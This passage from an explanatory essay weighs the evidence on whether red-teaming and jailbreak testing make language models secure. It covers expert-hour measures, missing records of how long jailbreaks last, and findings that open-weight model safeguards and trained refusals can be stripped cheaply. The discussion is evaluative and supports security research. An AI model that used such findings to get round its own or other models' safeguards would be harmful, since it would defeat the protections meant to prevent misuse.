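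The Almanack also argues more broadly that "a collection of great hacks" has not made AI systems secure. This is correct if secure means that experts can't break them, but the UK institute's later figures do show some improvement. Cattell himself has the more modest goal of making any break "expensive and short lived".

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, published by the research institute Data & Society in 2025, focuses more on who takes part and presents red teaming as a way to involve the public in judging AI systems. Public involvement may be worthwhile even if it does little for security, but evaluating it requires different evidence, such as whether companies act on what the public tells them.

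### The long-run data that nobody has

No large language model has a public history close to the decades that OpenBSD and OpenSSL have. ChatGPT had been public for only four years as of November 2026, and developers now replace their leading models within months. Several more specific gaps in the evidence would take less time to fill.

The UK institute's measure of expert hours covers the "expensive" half of Cattell's goal, but only for a few systems. A useful series of measurements would have equally skilled testers attack each new model with the same kinds of request and the same time limit. They would also need to retest an unchanged older model each year to measure how much of its resistance disappears as attackers learn.

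To show whether jailbreaks are short lived, developers would have to publish when someone first reported each one, when they blocked it and whether it worked again on a later model. No such record exists across the industry, although researchers have measured the equivalent vulnerability lifetimes for open-source software. Goldman found in 2025 that there was no public database of language-model vulnerabilities.

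Developers also don't publish comparable figures for how often people succeed in misusing their models, such as the number of successes per million conversations. Without these figures, we can't tell whether a model that experts need seven hours to break causes less harm than one they can break in ten minutes. There isn't a good comparison group either, because all the leading developers now test before release.

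Open-weight models may offer some evidence of how long protection built in before launch lasts without later repairs, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI found that experts could defeat the safeguards of such models very quickly, and that basic techniques could cheaply remove their trained refusals. This suggests that built-in protection doesn't last long once attackers have the model itself. But someone with the weights can switch off any classifiers and retrain the model, which users of a hosted service like ChatGPT can't do. These findings therefore don't show how long a launch test would protect a hosted model if its developer stopped making repairs.
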